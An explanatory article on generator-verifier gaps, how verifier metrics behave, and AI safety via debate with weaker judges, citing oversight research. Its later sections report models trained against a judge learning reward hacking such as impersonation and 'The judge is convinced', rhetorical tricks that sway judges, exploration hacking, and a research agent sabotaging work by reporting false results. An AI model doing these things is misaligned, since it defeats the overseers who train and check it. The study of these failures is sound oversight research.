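# Generator-verifier gaps and debate: self-checking, weaker judges and what the measurements show

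## What is a generator-verifier gap, and how is it calculated?

A generator-verifier gap is a measured difference between how well a language model produces answers and how well a model checks them. Recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a model may fail to name the capital of a small country but still answer correctly when asked whether a given city is that capital. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) opens with a similar pair of questions and warns that researchers use the same name for several distinct phenomena. Two people who both report a gap of ten points can mean different quantities, one that grows when the verifier improves and one that shrinks.

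A model that checks answers better than it produces them can filter its own answers and learn from those that pass. People also cite generator-verifier gaps in support of debate, a training proposal in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge picks the winner.

### Who produces and who checks

The generator is the model that produces the answer. The verifier is any model that labels an answer correct or incorrect, or picks the best of several. Both are usually ordinary language models with different prompts, so one model can fill both roles. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) told their verifiers to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, to reason step by step, and to finish with "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier sees the problem and the proposed answer, but not the true answer, which the researchers use to check its verdicts.

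When one model both produces and checks answers, the gap is a self-gap. When the generator and verifier differ in ability, it is a cross-capability gap. The case of most interest pairs a weaker verifier with a stronger generator, because anyone who supervises a more capable system is in the verifier's position. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) built five such pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In one, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judged answers from Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Working alone, Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. In other studies, a strong model checks a weak one's work, which is easier and provides little evidence about how well a weak model can supervise a strong one.

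The same formulas apply to all of these pairings. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes gap(f, g) for a generator f and a verifier g, and shortens it to gap(f) when a model checks itself. To interpret a reported "gap of five points", a reader needs to know which model was the generator and which was the verifier.

### What a verifier can get right and wrong

Suppose a generator answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A verifier then accepts 54 of the 60 right answers (90%) and 20 of the 40 wrong ones (50%). It rejects the other 6 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

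The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 50%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 74%, because the verifier accepted 54 correct answers and rejected 20 wrong ones out of 100. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 54 of 74, or about 73%.

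Macro-F1 is the plain mean of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. The first combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with the true positive rate (the share of right answers that are accepted), using an average that stays low if either is low. The second does the same for rejected answers. The two scores have equal weight, however many answers fall on each side. In the example they are 0.81 and 0.61, so macro-F1 is 0.71. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 for their judges because, they say, accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

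### Subtracting solving from checking

The most obvious formula is

verification accuracy − solving accuracy.

In the example, the gap is 74 − 60, or 14 points. Elasky and colleagues calculate it for the stronger model in each of their pairs, which scores 60–74% when solving and 76–91% when verifying, so the gap is always positive. Davidson and colleagues use the same subtraction for a model judging its own factual answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics with human labels on every step of a solution, applies it step by step. Three models checked their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* interprets this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks.

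That inference is less reliable than it looks, because the subtraction compares tasks that differ in how often guessing succeeds. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right but almost never produces a correct proof.

When the verifier judges the same answers that the solving rate counts, verification accuracy minus solving accuracy also equals the share of all answers that the verifier correctly rejected minus the share it wrongly rejected. In the example, this is 20 − 6 = 14. The result therefore depends heavily on how many wrong answers the generator gave.

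### Measuring what checking adds

Song and colleagues start from a different question: how much better do the answers get if someone uses the verifier's scores? Their definition is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

J(f) is the average quality of the generator's answers over a task. For a maths test, it is the share of answers that are correct. For the other term, the generator produces many answers to each problem and the verifier scores them. A rule turns each score into a weight, and the weights shift probability towards the answers with good scores. The simplest rule keeps only the answers that score above a threshold, and the term is then the share of those answers that are correct. In their main experiments, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem and had the verifier score each answer once.

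The reweighting is done separately for each problem. If the generator gives the same answer to a problem every time, as it does with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the likeliest next word, no verifier can improve the result and the gap is zero. A gap of zero can therefore come from a poor verifier or from a generator whose answers don't vary.

A small gap can also come from a generator with little left to improve. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore add a relative gap. For each problem, they divide the improvement by the distance between the generator's average score and the best possible score, then average over problems. An improvement from 60% to 70% on a problem covers a quarter of that distance, as does one from 96% to 97%.

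Lu and colleagues use a close relative, which they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

The measure is based on a generator that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With unlimited tries, they argue, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the verifier's precision. In the running example, precision is 73% and the generator alone is right 60% of the time, so the gain is 13 percentage points. This gain can be estimated from one round of verdicts, without resampling. They checked the estimate against actual resampling for 144 generator-verifier pairs, and the match improved as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

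With yes-or-no verdicts, the two definitions nearly coincide, but Song and colleagues compare answers within each problem, while Lu and colleagues pool the verdicts on all problems. If a generator always succeeds on 50 easy problems and always fails on 50 hard ones, and a verifier accepts every easy answer and rejects every hard one, pooled precision is 100% and the verifier gain is 50 points. Yet resampling would not fix any of the problems, because the generator never answers the hard ones correctly. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating the share of right answers among the accepted ones for each problem, then averaging across problems. The pooled version is fine as a quick estimate, but part of it may reflect the verifier's ability to tell hard problems from easy ones.

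A little algebra shows what drives the pooled gain. Write p for the generator's accuracy. Then

verifier gain = p × (1 − p) × (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) ÷ share of answers accepted.

The bracket in the middle is Youden's J, a long-standing measure from medical testing (different from the J of Song and colleagues). It is zero for a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, whatever the generator's accuracy. So the gain is positive exactly when the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The factor p × (1 − p) makes the gain shrink when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

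### One name, two opposite quantities

For Song and colleagues the gap is a good thing to have. It is the improvement that checking brings, and when it falls to zero, self-improvement has run out. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, want the gap to be small. They built Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers into a better one, and they define the gap as

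Pass@K − success rate.

Pass@K is the share of problems on which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. The success rate is the share on which the verifier picks a correct answer. Subtracting the success rate from Pass@K gives the share of problems on which the generator produced a correct answer but the verifier failed to choose it.

In an invented example, a generator's single answer is right on 60 of 100 problems. When it produces eight answers per problem, at least one is right on 80. A verifier that chooses among the eight picks a right answer on 68. The improvement over a single answer is 68 − 60 = 8 points, and the shortfall from the best possible choice is 80 − 68 = 12. With a better verifier that picks a right answer on 75, the improvement rises to 15 and the shortfall drops to 5. A better verifier therefore widens the gap for researchers who define it as the improvement and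 narrows it for those who define it as the shortfall.

In real measurements, the shortfall can be much larger than the improvement. A blog post on *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, describes a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They took 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer, a crude stand-in for a verifier, gave 45.5%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.8% of the questions. The improvement was therefore 2.6 points and the shortfall 37.3 points. A large shortfall is a sign of poor checking.

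One weakness of the shortfall is that random guessing can produce a large one on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 100 tries, but would be right only a quarter of the time on any single try. Its shortfall would be about 75 points even if it knew nothing. The blog post's figures for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, look like a mild case of this. Its 100 answers include a right one on 95.2% of the GPQA questions, more than the larger model manages, but its most common answer is right on only 30.7%. The blog post describes the general situation as a model that often already "knows" the answer, but scattered guessing seems the likelier explanation for some of these questions.

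Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, put the two uses into one fraction. They study terminal tasks, jobs that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task, and several models then tried to pick out an attempt that had succeeded. The score is

gap recovered = (success of the pick − Pass@1) ÷ (Pass@32 − Pass@1),

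where Pass@1 is the success rate of a random attempt. The top of the fraction is the improvement, and the bottom is the most that a perfect verifier could add. On the easier of their two task sets a random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect choice would have succeeded 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, checking its own attempts, reached 54.2%. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, reached 64.6% on the same attempts. So the small model recovered 28% of the available gain and the stronger one 53%. The small model's result is an improvement of 12.2 points or a shortfall of 30.8, and a paper could headline either.

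This fraction resembles the relative gap of Song and colleagues, but they divide by the distance to a perfect score, whereas Suvarna and colleagues divide by the distance to the best score the samples allow. In the invented example with eight answers per problem, the 8-point improvement is 40% of the 20 points that could be gained by always choosing the best sample. As a rough comparison, it is 20% of the 40 points needed for a perfect score.

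"Gap" is also used more loosely, to describe a situation rather than a measured quantity. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) cite the definition of Song and colleagues but describe a positive gap as a situation where correct solutions are hard to generate and relatively easy to verify. However, gap(f, g) does not measure how easy verification is. It can be positive when checking is hard and the verifier is only slightly better than chance, as long as the generator's answers vary.

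### What happens when the generator gets better

In the earlier example, the generator solves 60 problems in 100, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. A stronger generator might solve 90. Its ten errors would be harder to spot, so the same verifier might reject only 17% of them. The size of this drop is invented, but Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers do reject a smaller share of wrong answers as generators get stronger.

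The verifier still accepts 81 of the 90 right answers. It catches an average of 1.7 of the 10 wrong answers and passes the other 8.3. Its accuracy is 82.7%, up from 74%, even though it has become much worse at catching wrong answers, which is the part of the job that matters. That accuracy is below the generator's 90%, so the simple subtraction gives −7.3 points. Precision is 81 ÷ 89.3, or 90.7%, which gives a verifier gain of 0.7 points.

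Accuracy rose because most of the answers are now right, and this verifier is good at accepting right answers. The share of answers that are right is called the base rate. Any score that depends on the base rate can change even when the verifier's skill does not.

In the extreme case, a verifier needs no skill to produce a large gap. If a generator is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer without reading it is 90% accurate. Subtracting the solving accuracy gives a "gap" of 80 points, far larger than that of any careful verifier above. The comparison in *Hard2Verify* can have the same problem when applied to individual solutions. If most steps of a solution are wrong, a verifier can beat the solving rate by calling every step wrong.

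| | Generator right on 60 of 100 | Generator right on 90 of 100 | Generator right on 10 of 100, verifier rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| True negative rate | 50% | 17% | 100% |
| Verification accuracy | 74% | 82.7% | 90% |
| Accuracy minus solving accuracy | +14 | −7.3 | +80 |
| Accuracy minus the score for always giving the likelier verdict | +14 | −7.3 | 0 |
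| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 53.5% | 50% |
| Verifier gain | +13.0 | +0.7 | 0 |

Verification accuracy ranks the three cases in the reverse order of balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so a verifier with no skill scores 50%.

Davidson and colleagues correct a verifier's accuracy by subtracting the accuracy it would get by always giving the likelier verdict. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. This correction removes the false 80-point gap, but it changes nothing when the generator is right more than half the time, because the likelier verdict is then "correct" and its accuracy equals the solving accuracy. A verifier that always gives the same verdict therefore could not have produced the positive differences that Elasky and colleagues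 report at solving rates of 60–74%. The corrected score can still understate how useful a verifier is. With the generator that solves 90%, the score is negative for a verifier that helps a little, because it counts every rejected right answer as a full loss. Someone who can ask the generator for another answer loses much less.

Verifier gain handles this correctly, but precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the verifier accepts no answers. In that case, Zhou and colleagues set the score to the generator's own pass rate, which makes the gain zero. The gain is also zero when the verifier accepts every answer, but this needs no special rule.

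The size of the gain still depends on the base rate. If the verifier had still rejected half of the stronger generator's wrong answers, its gain would have been 4.2 points. So 8.8 points of the fall from 13.0 to 0.7 come from having fewer errors to remove, and the other 3.5 come from the errors being harder for the verifier to detect. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement doesn't remove this dependence, because with the verifier's rates unchanged the result is 32% for the weaker generator and 42% for the stronger one. Without the verifier's rates, a small gain with a strong generator is weak evidence that the verifier is bad.

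Macro-F1 exposes judges that always give the same verdict better than accuracy does, but it has no fixed score for zero skill. When 10% of answers are right, rejecting everything scores 0.47 and tossing a coin scores about 0.40. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues against macro-F1 for this kind of reason. It compares two judges on a set of responses, 8.3% of which break the rules. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. Accuracy and macro-F1 both favour the second judge, and balanced accuracy favours the first. The paper prefers balanced accuracy for comparing how often different models misbehave, where the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J. Someone choosing which answers to reward might reasonably weigh the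 two errors differently, and would then find the pair of rates more useful than any single score.

Raw accuracy and accuracy minus solving accuracy can both make a verifier with no skill look skilled. Balanced accuracy, verifier gain (with the fallback rule) and gap recovered do not have this problem. For a random pick, gap recovered is zero on average, while the plain shortfall can be large or small depending on the generator and the number of samples.

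The true positive and true negative rates depend on which wrong answers the verifier gets, but not on how many of the answers are wrong. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a model checking answers to a question about France's capital rejects "Banana" far more easily than "London". A verifier's true negative rate on a weak generator's blunders therefore can't be used to predict its rate on a strong generator's subtle mistakes, and two verifiers can be properly compared only when they have judged the same answers.

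## What does debate assume about refuting and judging?

Debate gives help to a verifier that would otherwise mark a strong model's answers alone. It adds a second strong model, which earns its reward by attacking the first one's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks whose results people cannot check directly.

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a model can imitate them. People can't perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. In still harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but it might be wrong about them, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Debate lets the two systems go back and forth until a person has heard enough to decide.

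### The debate game

The simplest version works like this:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards they can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

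Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Alaska looks better until Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, she resigns and Bob wins.

The judge in this story could have felt sure after Bob's first answer, and again after the passport objection, but each time a further fact would have changed the verdict. So the debate continues until one agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

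Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, even if Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska. This rule would be strange between friends, but it makes sense in training because if Alice keeps losing with Alaska, she learns to open with Hawaii.

The agents never discuss everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in each month. The possible arguments and replies form a tree with too many branches to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is informative only if the agents are good at debating. A strong Alice would have talked about jet lag instead of passports if she could have won that way, so her choice of passports is some evidence that the jet lag argument would have failed too.

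Go is a clearer example. When AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of roughly equal strength can tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game. A novice can then settle the question by counting the score, without assessing the move. Go makes debate look better than it is, though, because people who judge arguments have no rule like Go's that determines exactly who has won.

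### What has to be harder than what

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their support for the claim includes an analogy with complexity theory, in which perfect debaters let a limited judge settle a very large class of problems, and a small experiment with images of digits. Neither involves a person weighing arguments in words. They also played informal games in which two people argued over whether a photograph, hidden from a human judge, showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but they left formal tests for later.

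To refute a lie, an agent has to find the error and get the judge to see it. Later in their paper, Irving and colleagues restate the assumption with the words "given a human judge". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) likewise relies on an opponent who can refute a claim "in the eyes of the judge".

Irving and colleagues also assume that judging a debate is easier than debating. Human judging is slow and expensive, so they suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it handle most debates. They write that this model need not be as smart as the debaters, "by our assumption that judging debates is easier than debating".

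The central claim compares a liar with an opponent of equal ability, while the companion claim compares the judge with the debaters. Either could be true without the other. Two tax lawyers might always catch each other's tricks while a client listening to them can't tell who is right. Or the client might follow every argument while one lawyer hides a trick too well for the other to find.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the intended division of labour with a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI could pick out a few faulty lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they really were faulty. The AIs do the hard part of finding and explaining the flaw.

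### Four conditions

The two assumptions together require four things. Irving and colleagues do not divide them this way, so this is only one reading of their paper.

1. A critic as able as the author of a wrong answer can find a real flaw in it and state it. This compares two strong models. One has to produce a wrong answer that survives attack, and the other has to find the flaw and put it into words.
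2. The weaker judge can tell that the stated flaw is real. This compares the judge with the critic, but on an easier task, since the judge only checks a flaw that the critic had to find.
3. False objections and false defences do not move the judge as much as true ones do. This compares the judge's reactions to honest and dishonest statements.
4. If the judge cannot settle a dispute, the debaters can narrow it until the judge can. This compares what the judge is able to check with the smallest point to which the debaters can reduce their disagreement.

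None of these conditions requires the judge to assess the original answer unaided. The novice at the Go board would do this very badly but still meets every condition that concerns the judge.

### Finding a flaw and getting it recognised

A critic has an advantage over the author of a wrong answer because a single flaw is enough to refute it. Irving and colleagues want judges to rule for an agent that exposes one misleading argument, even if it leaves the opponent's other arguments unanswered. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every argument they ignore. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find their rule unintuitive. For example, a judge moved by an emotional argument may hold on to it after the opponent has refuted a duller one.

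The two agents need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Using the same model for both solves that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob has the easier task. An argument can contain a flaw that neither agent can find in a reasonable time, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and colleagues also consider letting each agent read the other's internal activations. They say this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", so an agent could know that its opponent was lying without being able to prove it to the judge.

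Even when the critic points out a real flaw, the judge may not recognise it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, decided wrongly. Twelve used questions from ProntoQA, a test of logical reasoning. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the dishonest argument.

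The other twelve debates used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and went wrong for more varied reasons. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a reading that suited its answer. The researchers looked only at failures, so none of these figures is an error rate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model. But the debates are good evidence that a critic can refute a wrong answer and still lose.

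### When the judge believes false objections

A judge who accepted every objection would recognise every real flaw. It would also reject every right answer that anyone objected to.

In an invented example, a critic finds a real flaw in 80% of wrong answers and makes up a false objection to the other 20% and to every right answer. The judge accepts 90% of the real flaws.

If the judge also accepts 30% of the false objections, it rejects 78% of the wrong answers (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%) and 30% of the right ones. With the same critic, a more gullible judge that accepts 80% of the false objections rejects 88% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. The gullible judge looks better if we measure only the share of wrong answers caught, but its verdicts are nearly worthless as a training signal, because it rewards right answers 20% of the time and wrong ones 12%.

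The gap between the two rejection rates has a simple formula:

wrong answers rejected − right answers rejected = share of wrong answers with a real flaw found × (real flaws accepted − false objections accepted).

This difference is also Youden's J for the debate as a whole, if one treats the critic and judge as a single verifier. If the judge accepts real flaws and false objections equally often, the bracketed term is zero and no critic can help.

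| Wrong answers in which the critic finds a real flaw | Real flaws the judge accepts | False objections the judge accepts | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% | 30% | 24 points |

Giving the gullible judge a perfect critic raises the difference only from 8 points to 10. The last row uses the more careful judge and adds false defences from whoever gave the wrong answer. These defences persuade the judge to dismiss a third of the real flaws it would otherwise have accepted, and the difference halves.

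The gullible judge's verdicts are still slightly useful to someone willing to discard five answers in six. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the judge accepts about 17, of which 12 are right. This raises the share of right answers from 60% to 71%.

The example makes the critic object every time, but in the original game Alice and Bob may agree. Irving and colleagues hope that training will make both of them honest, but agents learn honesty only if dishonesty loses. In front of the gullible judge, false objections to right answers succeed 80% of the time, so training would teach the critic to keep making them.

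Real judges respond to things other than the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

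The researchers kept only the tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge. A bigger gap in the evidence is that only one side used a trick in each debate. If both agents learned the same tricks, the effects might largely cancel out.

Models trained against a judge do learn such things. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained in Alice's role with no opponent learned to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Elasky and colleagues add that the judge must treat the critic's speech as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarise. A judge that takes objections on trust cannot tell real ones from false ones.

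### Narrowing a dispute

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the agents have to continue until they disagree about a single inference.

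Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who knows basic mathematics but has never heard of a functor can see that it must be unique, so Bob wins. Alice can't switch to another lemma because she has already committed to this one being the first mistake.

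Irving and colleagues expect this account of debate to leave readers uneasy, and it probably should. It assumes that people are good at checking inferences about things they don't understand, and that neither agent can slip in a step that only looks logical. The debate may also run to 100 statements when the judge can keep only three in mind at a time.

Some disputes may not narrow. If only the debaters saw how a coin landed, the judge has nothing to check and the debate is pointless. Other conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence. An agent can summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the total weight of the evidence is just the sum of the pieces, but Irving and colleagues are not sure that it works in general.

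They do suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to tell when narrowing has failed. If the opinion still swings back and forth with every statement at the end of the debate, the debate has not converged.

Further turns may help a weak judge more than a strong one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debates that ended with Bob's criticism to debates in which Alice could reply to it. Training with a weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. An extra turn gives the agents room to narrow the dispute, though Alice may simply repeat herself.

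### Judges who already have an opinion

If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his argument may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues connect this to belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by its logic. They expect well-trained agents to try to reduce or amplify the judge's bias. This would help debate if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt it if the reverse is true.

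They also think that above some minimum level of judging ability, only the agents' ability limits what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people reach that level.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. Biased judges who are willing to adjust when someone exposes their bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but judges who readily accept whatever supports their bias could become more biased, because agents would learn to supply it. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell stress that the threshold is "only intuition". There might be a very wide middle region, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short.

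Experiments so far suggest that debate can correct people's beliefs, at least somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, even among people with strong prior beliefs.

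AI judges did less well. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Since the two models started with almost the same accuracy, a judge's unaided accuracy looks like a poor guide to whether the judge is above or below the threshold, if there is one.

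Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. Voting amplifies the judges' existing ability, so as Irving and Askell point out, it can make weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad ones worse. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly.

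### What a safety case needs besides a good judge

A system trained by debate needs more than a good judge to be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period and hands over something like a research paper, then the developers reset the datacentre.

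The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company is using the agent.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues say plainly that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

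The judge's accuracy matters mainly for ensuring that playing the debate well means giving right answers. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't, because agents can learn to exploit them. A model that imitates human judges would decide the debates, so the developer has to limit systematic errors both in people's beliefs about the world and in the model's predictions of what people would say. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

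A low average rate of human error would not be enough to make debate reliable either. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that even if people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, trained debaters might steer their disputes towards strange questions that nearly all fall in the remaining 1%. The post proposes letting Bob, who is trying to show that Alice is wrong, overrule the human answers to a small fixed share of questions. Alice can then win only if her argument still holds when any such share of the answers is wrong. The developer still has to decide which questions to measure that share against, and the questions people normally get may be very different from the ones debaters bring them.

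Even with a perfect judge, the same link needs a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind also needs stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to individual claims don't change the final answer.

A different problem for the claim about training is that an agent might deliberately avoid certain good arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The developer would need evidence that the agent isn't doing this, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get it. Irving and colleagues had already described an unintentional failure, in which both agents become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and can then be beaten by whichever agent starts lying again first.

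To keep the error rate low during deployment, the developer continues to hold debates about the agent's answers and actions and retrains the agent on the results. This works only where stakes are low, meaning that the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late to prevent the harm.

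## What does it show when a model checks its own answers?

When two copies of one model debate, the critic is exactly as capable as the author of the answer. The same is true when a model checks its own answers, which is the simplest experiment of this kind. The published results look contradictory. Some show a clear gain, some show none, and some show that models are worse at checking answers than at solving problems. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which model did the checking, who wrote the answers, and how the researchers prompted the checker.

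### Base models on school maths

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The main tests were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Each model generated 128 answers to each question and then scored them. In the quickest scoring method, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In two others, the model wrote out its reasoning first, then gave a yes-or-no verdict in one and a mark from 1 to 10 in the other.

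Nearly all methods produced no gain in the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, although these models could solve some of the problems. Song and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires a minimum level of reasoning ability. Their figures for the Qwen-2 family suggest that the pattern is less clear. The table gives the self-gap in percentage points, using the cut-offs that had worked best, which probably makes every figure slightly too high.

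| Qwen-2 model | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a mark | Answers that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.11 |
| 1.5B | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.61 |
| 7B | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 5.46 |
| 72B | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.65 |

With the probability method, the smallest model gained more than the largest, but gained almost nothing when it had to write out reasons first. Perhaps its probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, and that information is lost when it writes out reasons. Some mid-sized models from other generations showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of zero or less under the probability method and a positive gap with written reasoning.

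So a self-gap depends on both the model and how it is asked to check its answers. *V1* (2026) reports a similar effect with newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model compared its answers in pairs instead of grading them one at a time, the accuracy of its final choice rose by up to 10%.

The best-known result from Song and colleagues is that the relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it, grows with the computing power used to train the model. This holds only for some checking methods, such as marking answers out of ten. Judging by the table, the plain gap shows no such trend. Part of the growth may be arithmetic, because a two-point gain is a larger share of the remaining error for a more accurate model. The finding is still real, but it concerns the share of remaining error a model can remove, and it doesn't mean that bigger models gain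 more points by checking themselves.

### Repeated rounds

A model that can pick out its better answers can also train on them. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model answered the questions, checked its answers, and trained on the ones it accepted. The generator-verifier gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. With the probability method, this took one round.

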